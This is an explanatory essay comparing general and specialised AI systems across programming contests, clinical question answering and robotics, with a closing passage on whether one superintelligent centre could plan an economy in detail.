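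Real problems are an unusual selection from all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the built-in preferences of neural networks suit that structure well. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is useful to a doctor, a mechanic and an accountant. If simpler problems count for more than complicated ones, some learning methods do beat others on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* describes methods that would do well on every structured classification problem, although a real computer could only approach their answers without ever finishing the calculation.

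Simplicity helps less with search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) finds only a quite small advantage, because some problems are simple to describe but still hard to solve. If one box in a million holds a prize, the problem takes one sentence to describe, but a searcher without a hint has to open about half a million boxes on average. General intelligence doesn't shorten that search, and a specialist's training does so only if prizes tend to turn up in the same places.

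### When one skill gets in the way of another

The theorem does not settle whether a system that learns many real jobs does each of them worse than a system that learns only that job. Researchers call it negative transfer when training on one task harms performance on another, and positive transfer when it helps.

When tasks share parameters, learning one can improve or worsen performance on another. Training on task A moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on A. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients, the directions in which the errors on tasks A and B rise fastest. A small training step of size η on task A then changes the error on task B by roughly −η(g_A · g_B). Learning A therefore improves B if the gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes the product positive, and worsens B if they point in opposing directions.

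The amount of data matters as well as the similarity of the tasks. Suppose two hospitals want to predict how long a hip operation takes. The true averages are 90 minutes at one and 94 at the other, and individual operations at each have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Each hospital could average its own n records, or they could pool all 2n.

An estimate from one hospital's own n records has an expected squared error of 100/n. Pooling both hospitals' records halves this to 50/n but adds 4, because the pooled average tends towards 92 minutes, which is two minutes off for each hospital. Pooling is better when n is below 12.5, so the hospitals should share one estimate if they have twelve or fewer records each and keep separate estimates if they have more.

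A larger model can learn both what the two hospitals have in common and how they differ, so it doesn't have to settle on one number for both. This keeps the benefit of pooling without the two-minute error, which means specialists don't necessarily win even when there is plenty of data. Negative transfer is therefore probably a bigger problem for small models than for large ones.

A general model can also lose skills if it later trains on one subject alone, which researchers call forgetting, but the loss can be slight. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that Google's MedGemma models, which are medical versions of its general Gemma 3 models, score only slightly lower on general tests than Gemma models of the same size.

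### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest in which school pupils write programs to solve six hard problems. It is useful for comparing generalists with specialists because every program is marked automatically using hidden tests, and AI companies have tried both kinds of system on it.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialist that OpenAI built for the 2024 contest. OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on programming and added a strategy its engineers had designed by hand. The system split each problem into subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then ran the programs on test inputs it had generated, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

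OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random for each problem would have earned about 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So the system had often written a good program but not selected it for submission.

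OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the contest strategy. o3 generated about 1,000 programs per problem, submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, and scored 395.64. During training it had learned some of the engineers' tricks without being taught them, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check the answers of a fast one.

o3's win can't be credited to generality alone, because o3 was also newer. It had more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and the version that attempted the IOI problems had more recent training data. The comparison also doesn't show what the hand-built strategy would have added to o3.

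Ratings from the contest site CodeForces provide a little evidence. o1 was rated 1673, and the extra training and full strategy raised this by 541 points to 2214. An early version of o3 reached 2724, which is 1,051 points above o1. Moving to the next general model therefore raised the rating about twice as much as specialising o1 did.

Specialists soon caught up by starting from newer general models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) describes a system that uses a hand-built method to choose among programs written by gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The system achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems.

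Several of the same NVIDIA researchers then specialised the models themselves. For *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 contest problems and had a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write worked solutions. They used these to train a small and a large model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. The scores below are for a single attempt at each problem. ICPC is a contest for university teams, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of contest problems.

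| Model | Kind | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | General, small | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC | Specialised, small | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron Ultra | General, large | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC | Specialised, large | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | General, wrote the solutions | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

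Specialising the small model more than doubled its scores, bringing it roughly level with the large general model, which uses about 18 times as many parameters on each word. The large model gained much less from specialising, perhaps because it was already good at programming. GLM-5.2, a general model from another company, beat both specialists on every test. When Ficek and colleagues retrained Ultra-CC on GLM-5.2's solutions, it reached 59.4% on the IOI problems, still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%.

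They ran that version unofficially and without supervision during the 2026 olympiad, under the contestants' time limits and submission rules. The system submitted ten programs per problem, used the scores to write better ones, and repeated this for five rounds. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27.

This took up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. To fit in more attempts, the team compressed the model, which made it 3.7 times faster but lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems by 6.6 percentage points. They also adapted the last round for the contest. Their standard procedure averaged 521.72 over five later runs, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8, so the adaptation may not have made much difference.

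Ultra-CC therefore beat the best human, but nobody has shown that it would beat the best generalist. A fair test would give GLM-5.2 the same chips and the same five rounds.

### Questions from doctors

Medicine has no hidden test to mark every answer, so results depend more on who asks the questions and who judges the answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, clearly outperformed three general models that could search the web. The study used 620 questions that American doctors had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. 149 doctors compared pairs of answers from the systems without knowing which system had written which.

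Each system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 scored −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −2.1 and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. OpenEvidence's highest score was for the quality of its sources, at +38.8. This suggests its advantage may come partly from the material it draws on, and not only from how well it reasons about medicine.

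OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers are not affiliated with the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. The lead remained among doctors without an OpenEvidence account. It also remained on questions from OpenAI's HealthBench test set, but the accuracy margin fell to 14.1 points.

Feng and colleagues discuss another recent study that found the opposite, that general tools outperformed specialised ones, including OpenEvidence. In that study, 12 doctors from a single institution marked answers to questions that users had put to an organisation's ChatGPT system. Each kind of tool therefore did better on questions its own users had asked. Doctors may well take different questions to different tools, so both results could be right.

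Generalists have done better in tests of models without a product around them. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models on medical cases, and the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, comfortably ahead of the best medical model. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma-27B often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper cautions that this doesn't show medical training is useless, since the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. The comparison of o1-ioi with o3 has the same problem.

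*CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compares some medical models with the general models they were adapted from, testing how well they critically appraise scientific articles. Scores were mostly similar, some of the general models did better, and only one pair differed by a statistically significant amount. Medical training seems to have added very little on this test.

Whether a specialist or a generalist does better also depends on the type of question. In *PsychiatryBench*, the specialist MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 80.2%. It beat nearly all the general models at identifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on sequences of linked questions, where the best general models scored around 96%. A hospital could reasonably use the specialist to classify cases and a generalist to plan treatment.

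### Where specialists are hard to replace

Chess engines have an advantage in speed that better reasoning alone won't remove. Even at a tenth of a second per position, a language model would need more than a day to cover the million positions an engine can examine in one second.

Predicting protein shapes and forecasting the weather also take large numerical calculations that are awkward to do in words. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records and produces a ten-day forecast for more than a million points around the globe in under a minute. A general model would have to run a similar calculation to match it, and the easiest way to do that is to run GraphCast, just as Byrnes's general AI would download AlphaFold.

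Small specialists have a cost advantage even in jobs that a language model can do well. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the smallest MedGemma model, with 4 billion parameters, and the most expensive model in its comparison. If the expensive model cost ten cents a question, a million questions would cost $100,000, and the small model could answer them for $200. By the break-even rule, a busy hospital would quickly recover the cost of building the specialist.

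But the small model often isn't good enough. On *LiveMedBench*, even the larger, 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored only 5.9%. That was about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper general models, and far below GPT-5.2.

Small specialists look better when the job depends on local rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tested models on sorting patients' online requests. MacBERT, a model with only 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on the hospital's own data, beat both Qwen2.5-7B, a general model about 70 times its size, and HuatuoGPT-II, a medical one. Neither of the larger models had trained on that data, so the comparison was uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. But they argue convincingly that knowledge of how a diabetes drug works isn't enough to work out which requests this hospital files as prescription refills. A general model might do much better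 after training on the same records, but it would cost more to run.

### An auction between a generalist and specialists

In all these comparisons, people decided which system would do which job. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead lets AI agents compete for the work. At each step, the agents that consider themselves suited to the situation bid to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent that completes the task collects a reward.

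Suppose three agents act in turn, with bids of 2, 3 and 5, and the last one earns a reward of 10. The first pays 2 and receives 3 from the second, so it gains 1. The second gains 2 and the third gains 5. An agent therefore makes money by leaving the work in a state that another agent will pay to take over, and no central manager has to judge its contribution.

Agents also pay rent. Those that run out of money disappear, and altered versions replace them, while rich agents produce slightly altered offspring. Each newcomer enters with a bid just above its rivals', so it gets at least one chance to act, and after that its bid never changes.

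One experiment used 30 questions about company finances for training and 20 for testing. There were four tools, including a search of company filings and a web search, and each specialist could use only one. After training, the group of specialists answered 12 of the 20 test questions correctly (60%), compared with 9 (45%) for a single agent that had all four tools. In a separate set of tests the group averaged 52.5%, so its usual advantage may be only one or two questions.

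The researchers then added a generalist with all four tools to the auctions. Broad access was not enough for its descendants to take over. They multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks, then shrank back to a single agent, while the groups specialising in filings and in web search each grew to between five and eight agents.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the agents' instructions changed. The filings specialist learned to check the exact company, the fiscal year, and whether a figure covered the whole business or one segment. The generalist picked up general advice about being careful, which was sensible but gave it no particular advantage at any one step.

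All the agents ran on the same fixed model but differed in their instructions, tools, bids and wealth, so the specialists had no specialised training. Narrow roles did better than a broad one among copies with the same knowledge, much as TrainExplorer's divided roles did. The result is therefore only weak evidence on whether a narrowly trained model would beat a general one. The number of agents of each kind is also an imperfect measure of success, because it doesn't show how much of the work each kind did.

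Other results from the same system give less support for dividing the work. On mathematics problems, the group's best run reached 57.0%, but its average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent. On scientific research questions, the reasoning agent gradually took over checks from other agents. An early success took ten steps and involved all five roles, while a later one took three steps, although 14 agents were available, and the separate checkers abstained.

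That agent also shows positive transfer. Its instructions were developed on questions about cosmology, dark matter, salt chemistry and drug receptors, then helped with a question in spectroscopy, a field they had not covered. The agent carried over routines, such as counting the equations before trying to solve for the unknowns. The researchers present this as a case study rather than a controlled test, but the result is what we would expect if good reasoning is partly the same skill in every field.

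### One network with many parts

The count of generalists and specialists becomes harder when a single model contains its own specialists. Many large language models now use a design called a mixture of experts. At certain layers, the network has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router. For each word, or piece of a word, the router scores the experts and passes the input x to the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is then

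y = Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(x),

where the sum covers only the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i produces, and wᵢ is the weight the router gives it.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time, and Nemotron Nano uses 3 billion out of 30 billion. This removes part of the small specialist's advantage, because a general model can store a lot of knowledge without using all of it for every word. It helps less with memory, because the parameters not in use still have to be stored. At two bytes per parameter, Ultra needs about 1,100 gigabytes. MacBERT would need about 0.2 gigabytes, so a hospital could run it on an ordinary computer.

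The "experts" in a network needn't match human professions such as chemist or lawyer. Training creates them together with the router, and nobody assigns each one a specialty. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model, it found no obvious division by subject, although the router did respond to patterns in syntax.

An older proposal, closer to a team of specialists, is a "Big Switch" that would send each task to a suitable narrow system. The computer scientist Alan Bundy wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that researchers generally considered this inadequate, because people combine several mental processes on one task and a switch can't do that. He expected "a zoo of highly diverse AI machines", with people coordinating them.

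A mixture of experts can combine its parts within a single sentence, since the router makes a new choice for every word and at many layers. That partly answers Bundy's objection and is a good reason to count the model as one generalist. An expert from inside Nemotron Ultra can't do any job by itself, whereas AlphaFold can predict protein shapes on its own. A company that puts a switch in front of AlphaFold, a chess engine and a translation model has three specialists, even if it sells them under one name.

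## The cleaning robot: who controls physical work

Physical work depends on the shape of the machine as well as the model that controls it, and on how far the machine is from the computer running that model. Developers can run a general model and a specialised one on the same chip, but they can't turn a humanoid robot into a floor scrubber by installing new software.

### What people buy

Most robots on sale today have specialised bodies. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, makers sold almost 34.2 million consumer service robots in 2025, mostly household machines. They also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, of which transport machines were the largest group and cleaning machines, mainly for floors, the third largest. Makers sold only about 7,000 full-size humanoids.

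These counts come from a sample of 238 suppliers, which the International Federation of Robotics does not scale up to the whole industry, so the ratio is rough. It also partly reflects how new humanoids are. But the federation adds that most uses of humanoids are still specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Many buyers are therefore using a general-purpose body for a narrow job.

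A humanoid robot is worth buying only if it can do enough of the chores that no cheap machine does. Suppose a robot vacuum costs $500 and a humanoid costs $20,000. A household could buy forty single-purpose machines at $500 each for the price of the humanoid, and few homes have forty chores worth automating. But nobody sells a $500 machine that makes beds or picks socks up off the stairs.

A humanoid also has to do chores one at a time. A vacuum, a washing machine and a dishwasher can all run at once, whereas one humanoid with six two-hour chores needs twelve hours. Contrary Research lists a five-hour runtime for Figure 01, an early humanoid from the American company Figure, so that robot would have to recharge at least twice.

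The humanoid robot Figure 01 could move at 1.2 metres per second. Pushing a mop 40 cm wide at that speed, it would cover about 1,700 square metres an hour if it never stopped or rinsed the mop. A scrubber with an 80 cm brush would cover twice as much at the same speed, so an intelligent humanoid might use a scrubber instead.

### Whether a humanoid can do the rest

The usual argument for humanoid robots is that people built the world to suit human bodies. One machine of roughly human size and shape could therefore use door handles, stairs and kitchen shelves without anyone rebuilding the house. In *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, the company Figure describes moving the same model, Helix, from folding laundry and rearranging packages to loading dishes.

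Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* goes further. It describes a robot that walked to a dishwasher, emptied it, put the dishes in cabinets across the room, then loaded it again and started it. The job took four minutes and 61 actions. When its hands were full, the robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot, which a box on wheels could not have done. This is the maker's own account of one successful run, so it doesn't show how often the robot would fail. The robot also still relied on a specialised machine, the dishwasher, to wash the dishes.

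Mass production could help humanoids too. If one design did a hundred jobs, a factory could make millions of copies instead of a few thousand each of a hundred designs. Raising humanoid sales from 7,000 a year to the current level for consumer robots would take about twelve doublings. If each doubling cut the cost by 15%, a $20,000 humanoid would then cost about $2,800. For now, though, specialised machines benefit more from scale because factories already make them by the million.

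Rodney Brooks doubts that humanoids will become useful enough to reach such numbers soon. He co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum, so he has experience selling specialised cleaning robots and perhaps some fondness for them. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that the billions of dollars going into training today's humanoids will not make them dexterous. His main reason is that people rely constantly on touch when they handle things, while companies have been training robots mostly on what cameras can record. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune, Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

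Scientific American quotes Brooks's advice to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because it might fall. Figure 01 weighed 60 kg. A floor scrubber has no legs, so it doesn't pose this risk. Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the people working on the problem, had said in March 2025 that it was only a few years from being solved.

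Figure has since added some of what Brooks found missing. Its newer robot has cameras in its palms and sensors in its fingertips that can detect a force of three grams. Figure shows it taking a single pill out of an organiser and pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe, which would be very hard by sight alone. But Figure chose these demonstrations, and a hospital would want to know how reliably the robot performs such tasks over many repetitions.

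Brooks does expect plenty of humanoid robots within fifteen years, but he thinks they won't look like today's models or like people. For example, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base could reach most shelves and would be less likely to topple. It would be more general than a vacuum and more specialised than a person, but it would probably still do worse than the scrubber at cleaning one flat floor.

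### Slow planners and fast limbs

Any robot that does varied work needs a large model to understand unfamiliar requests. Large models are slow, but the robot has to adjust its grip many times a second to keep hold of a wet plate. Engineers now commonly give these two jobs to separate layers of the control system. Many of the models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into movements.

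Figure's *Helix* describes how the company's first version does this. The slower layer, System 2, interprets the scene and the instruction. Told to pick up "the desert item", it identifies a toy cactus as the match. It then passes a list of numbers representing the goal to System 1, a much smaller network that converts them into positions for the wrists, fingers and torso. Helix 02 added System 0, which handles balance and contact.

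| Layer | What it handles | Parameters | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Scene, language and goals | 7 billion | 7–9 |
| System 1 | Movements of the joints | 80 million | 200 |
| System 0 | Balance and contact | 10 million | 1,000 |

The sizes of the upper two layers are those of the original Helix. At eight new goals a second, System 1 makes about 25 adjustments per goal, so it is always working from a slightly old one. Figure trained the two layers with a matching delay so that System 1 would learn to cope with it. All of this runs on chips inside the robot.

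System 2 does not plan the robot's footsteps or coordinate its arms and legs. So even inside one machine, with one owner and one goal, the part that interprets the job leaves most of the details to other parts. Running the 7-billion-parameter model 200 times a second instead of eight would take 25 times as much computing, mostly to re-analyse a kitchen that had barely changed.

Google DeepMind uses a similar division in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). An orchestrator plans the steps of a job and checks when each one is finished. It treats the action model that moves the robot as a "specialized tool". To pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator checks the weather forecast and the traveller's itinerary, then tells the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model breaks that instruction into movements lasting a few seconds.

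On eight long jobs, such as sorting rubbish by local rules, the action model earned at most 44% of the available progress points alone, but often nearly 80% with the orchestrator. When the orchestrator was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary general model, 44.5% of cases ended in failure. That fell to 22% with a version of Gemini that Google had trained further on physical reasoning, and most of the improvement came from better plans. This version kept its general abilities, so the best planner here was a generalist with some extra training for the job.

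*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) shows that an action model may understand little on its own. The paper tested π0.5, a well-known model from the start-up Physical Intelligence. When told which object to move and where, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. When it had to work out which object would fix a broken mug (the glue), or which was the smallest, it failed every time. Pigey, the paper's own system, succeeded every time on the same tasks. Each task had only five attempts, but a gap between 0% and 100% is unlikely to be luck.

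The layers can run in different places. In the first version of *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a large model in the cloud returned its output in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot turned that output into movements. About a quarter of a second passed between the camera image and the resulting commands. The robot still made 50 movements a second, because each output contained a batch of them. If the robot waited for one output before requesting the next, each batch would need about thirteen movements to cover the delay.

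### The same model in many places

A single action model can already control several kinds of body. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* ran one set of weights on a two-armed table-top robot, a pair of industrial arms and a humanoid. Each robot could do some tasks even though Google had collected the training data for them only on another robot. The humanoid, which had the least data of its own, gained the most from the other robots' data. Training a separate model for each machine therefore looks less necessary.

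Physical Intelligence is trying to build one model that can control any robot. The company says on its website that its April 2025 model, π0.5, could clean up a kitchen or bedroom that was new to it. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test, run from September to October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Local operators invented tasks with whatever objects were at hand and had two systems attempt each one. The operators did not know which system was which.

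The robots mostly failed at tasks they had not been specifically trained for. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, such as stacking, folding or opening a drawer. The overall success rate was 30.7% on tasks the operators rated easy and 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

Nguyen and colleagues also had three general AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, control some of the robots. In 901 comparisons with specialised robot models, the general models got further in 394, less far in 265 and tied in 242. On average, Claude and GPT-6 Astra did better than the specialised models, and Grok did worse. These results are encouraging for the view that a general mind could do physical work, but they mostly show that good general models still fail, though slightly less badly than specialised ones.

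Practice on the task helped a lot. In a second test, each robot model trained on 100 human demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot at the same site, and then attempted it 25 times. π0.5 succeeded 84% of the time with a single research-grade arm and 93.6% with a two-armed robot, which it used to sweep up with a dustpan and brush correctly in all 25 attempts. With a cheaper arm, its success rate fell to 77.6%, below the 82.4% that Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 achieved with the same arm.

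On the G1, a walking humanoid, no model completed any of the five tasks even once. This isn't a clean comparison of robot bodies, because the tasks differed between robots and the humanoid's required it to move around as well as handle things. Still, the result fits Brooks's forecast better than Figure's videos do. The ranking of the models also changed a lot between robots, which suggests that a buyer needs to know which robot a model will control before choosing the best one.

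Physical Intelligence reports better results for newer models. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a laundry robot running π0.6 worked without help 92% of the time, and a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour. At that rate, the laundry robot would need about 38 minutes of human help in an eight-hour shift, so one attendant could look after about twelve such robots if no two needed help at once.

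Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims that the successor model performs as well as models fine-tuned for single tasks, and that it folded laundry with a new robot for which the company had no laundry data. Nguyen and colleagues did not test π0.7. If outsiders confirm these results, a cleaning company would have less reason to train a model for each chore, though it would still have reason to buy different machines.

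### How far away the controller can be

If one model can control many robots, a superintelligence might try to move all of them from a single data centre. Light sets a limit on this. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a controller d kilometres away that computes for c milliseconds needs at least

2d/200 + c milliseconds

to react to anything the robot senses. A controller 1,000 km away needs 10 milliseconds for the round trip before it has computed anything. A loop that runs 200 times a second, like System 1's, allows only 5.

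| Updates per second | Time for each | Greatest distance, with no computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 ms | 10,000 km |
| 50 | 20 ms | 2,000 km |
| 200 | 5 ms | 500 km |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 100 km |

Computing time shortens these distances. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) puts one run of π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, at 3.18 milliseconds on Nvidia's B100 chip. In a 5-millisecond loop, that leaves 1.82 milliseconds for the signal, which limits the distance to 182 km. The older H100 takes 6.15 milliseconds, so it would miss the deadline at any distance. Real networks reduce the range further because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

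The deadline matters when, for example, a plate slips out of a robot's hand. The plate falls about a tenth of a millimetre in the first 5 milliseconds and 5 centimetres in the first 100. A controller on the robot can tighten the grip before the plate has noticeably moved, but instructions from another continent would arrive after it has left the hand.

For slower decisions, a distant computer can be quicker than the robot's own. The π0 model takes 52.57 milliseconds on the Jetson Thor, a chip designed for robots. An H100 is so much faster that it could be up to about 4,600 km away and still, in principle, return a result sooner. In practice the advantage may be smaller. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) gives 70 to 80 milliseconds for similar models on an A100, while *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* gives 16 for the same chip. At ten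 updates a second, each update has 100 milliseconds. If the model takes 80 and moving images through common robot software takes up to 18, as little as 2 milliseconds could remain for the network, which would limit the distance to 200 km.

Engineers can also place the model farther from the robot by sending movements in batches. π0 produces 50 at a time, so the robot can carry on while the next batch is on its way. According to the blog post *The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026), a co-founder of Physical Intelligence said on a podcast that the company uses a model in a data centre for almost all of its robot evaluations, including coffee-making and laundry. Since October 2026 the company has offered customers the same arrangement for their own robots. A remote model can therefore choose a robot's detailed movements, as long as it chooses them in advance.

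A robot that chooses its movements in advance can still lose time waiting for the next batch. In *vla.cpp* (2026), a robot arm carried out 25 movements at 20 a second, then stood still until the next 25 arrived. If each batch takes L seconds to compute, the arm averages roughly 25/(L + 1.25) movements a second. When L rose from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, the measured speed fell from 17.7 to 5.0 movements a second, close to the formula's predictions.

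The arm could avoid the pauses by requesting the next batch early, but then the answer would be based on an older image. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes this as a choice between waiting and acting on a scene that may have changed. For a parcel-handling robot in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026), raising the added delay from 50 to 100 milliseconds cut output by 6.3%, and raising it to 150 cut output by another 18%. Fifty milliseconds is the round trip to a server 5,000 km away. A warehouse might accept the 6.3% loss in return for a better model, but probably not the further 18%.

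A large site can put a computer between the robot and the distant data centre. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) argues for a server inside the factory that runs the models for many robots. A hospital could put a similar server in its basement, where the signal delay would be negligible and the chips could be much larger than any a scrubber can carry. The robot would probably still handle the quickest reactions itself, because it has to stay upright if the wireless connection drops.

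### What a distant centre could still decide

Fast control has to be local, but slower decisions can be made centrally. A data centre on another continent could decide which ward to clean first, which cloth to use and which way round the bed to go, since none of those decisions has to happen within 5 milliseconds. It could leave only the reflexes to the robot. Physics therefore rules out central control only in its most literal form, where the centre reacts to every slip of every wheel. A separate question is whether a centre would know enough to make all the slower decisions well across an entire economy.

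The centre could also train the robots' reflexes in advance. Two of Figure's robots put away groceries together using identical weights; one was told to hand over a bag of cookies and the other to take it. A superintelligence could install the same controller in ten million robots and replace it every night. Each robot would choose its own movements, but all would respond to a slipping plate as the centre had trained them to. The controller could be a full copy of the central model if the robot's chip were fast enough, or a small distilled model like those in Patel's company.

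The need for local control is therefore no evidence against the claim that one system would run everything, because the delay would be the same whether ten million controllers belonged to one system or to a hundred rival companies. If all the controllers shared one set of weights, an update that made one scrubber misjudge wet tiles would do the same to scrubbers in every hospital by morning.

The claim about production has the least support, since even a superintelligent humanoid would want the wide brush for a large floor, and current sales suggest that buyers prefer the brush without the humanoid. The tests are less informative about ability, because they show only what the models of 2026 could do. A superintelligence could, for example, collect its own 100 demonstrations or design a better hand.

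## Whether one centre could direct everything in detail

A data centre on another continent would react too slowly to catch a slipping plate, but it would have time to decide how many plates a hospital should buy, which factory should make them and what that factory should stop producing to free up capacity. A superintelligence that ran a whole economy would have to make billions of such decisions and keep them consistent with one another. Economists argued about whether any central authority could do this long before anyone thought of giving the job to a machine.

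### The planning dispute

Ludwig von Mises opened the dispute in 1920 with an argument against socialism. If the state owns every factory, nobody buys or sells factories or machines, so they have no market prices. Without those prices, planners can't tell whether a tonne of steel would do more good in a bridge or in hospital beds. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would raise the price of anything that ran short, lower the price of anything that piled up, and let consumers choose what to buy.

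Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that this assumed the planner already had the facts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) retell the exchange in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* and quote Hayek's phrase for what the planner would lack, "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a dispatcher knows which lorry will drive home half empty tonight, and a head cleaner knows which ward's floor drains badly. Such knowledge is local and keeps changing, and people often can't put it into words, but in a market they don't have to. If disinfectant runs short, its price rises, and a hospital manager can respond by using less without knowing what caused the shortage.

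Computers gave the planners new hope. According to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, which worried the US government enough for the CIA to set up a taskforce. Lange came to describe the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the argument, even if Hayek was right at the time.

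AI weakens some steps of Hayek's argument, most of all the claim that knowledge is local. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that Walmart's analysts in Arkansas can now see such patterns in the sales data from every till. A model can also learn unspoken knowledge from recordings of experts at work, without anyone explaining what they are doing. Constant change is less of an obstacle to a centre that can receive and process new data every second.

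People's reasons for keeping knowledge to themselves are harder to remove. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek against centralised intelligence, describing productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately". The economics blogger DBx (2026), who quotes the statement from the Wall Street Journal, goes too far in adding that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can, since AI can read a billion receipts. But a factory manager who expects a tougher target next year has a reason to understate what the factory can make, and better analysis of false reports only partly solves this. Sensors would help more, if the manager couldn't tamper with them.

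Some knowledge also doesn't exist yet when the planner needs it. Nobody knows whether patients will put up with a slower, quieter cleaning robot until a hospital tries one. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports a related view from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who draws on a 1964 essay by Hayek to argue that AI can't gather enough data to forecast systems whose parts influence one another. A superintelligence that controlled most of the machines would have less to forecast, because it would know what they were about to do, but it would still have to forecast people, weather and disease.

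### When local knowledge can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn the dispute into a small mathematical model with a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. All three put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They put in more if they expect to keep more of the proceeds, and their share depends partly on what they could earn if negotiations broke down. A manager who owns her ovens could carry on alone, so she can expect a larger share than a manager who would be left without any.

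Let v be the value of a manager's extra effort when she and headquarters run her café separately from the other café. The coordination multiplier λ is how many times as valuable that effort is when headquarters directs both cafés together. The autonomy parameter α is the fraction of v she could achieve with no help from headquarters.

The model shares out the proceeds by averaging over the six orders in which the three parties could join the business. In two of those orders the manager joins last, and her contribution is then the same whoever owns the ovens. The other four give her an incentive of

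λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns her own.

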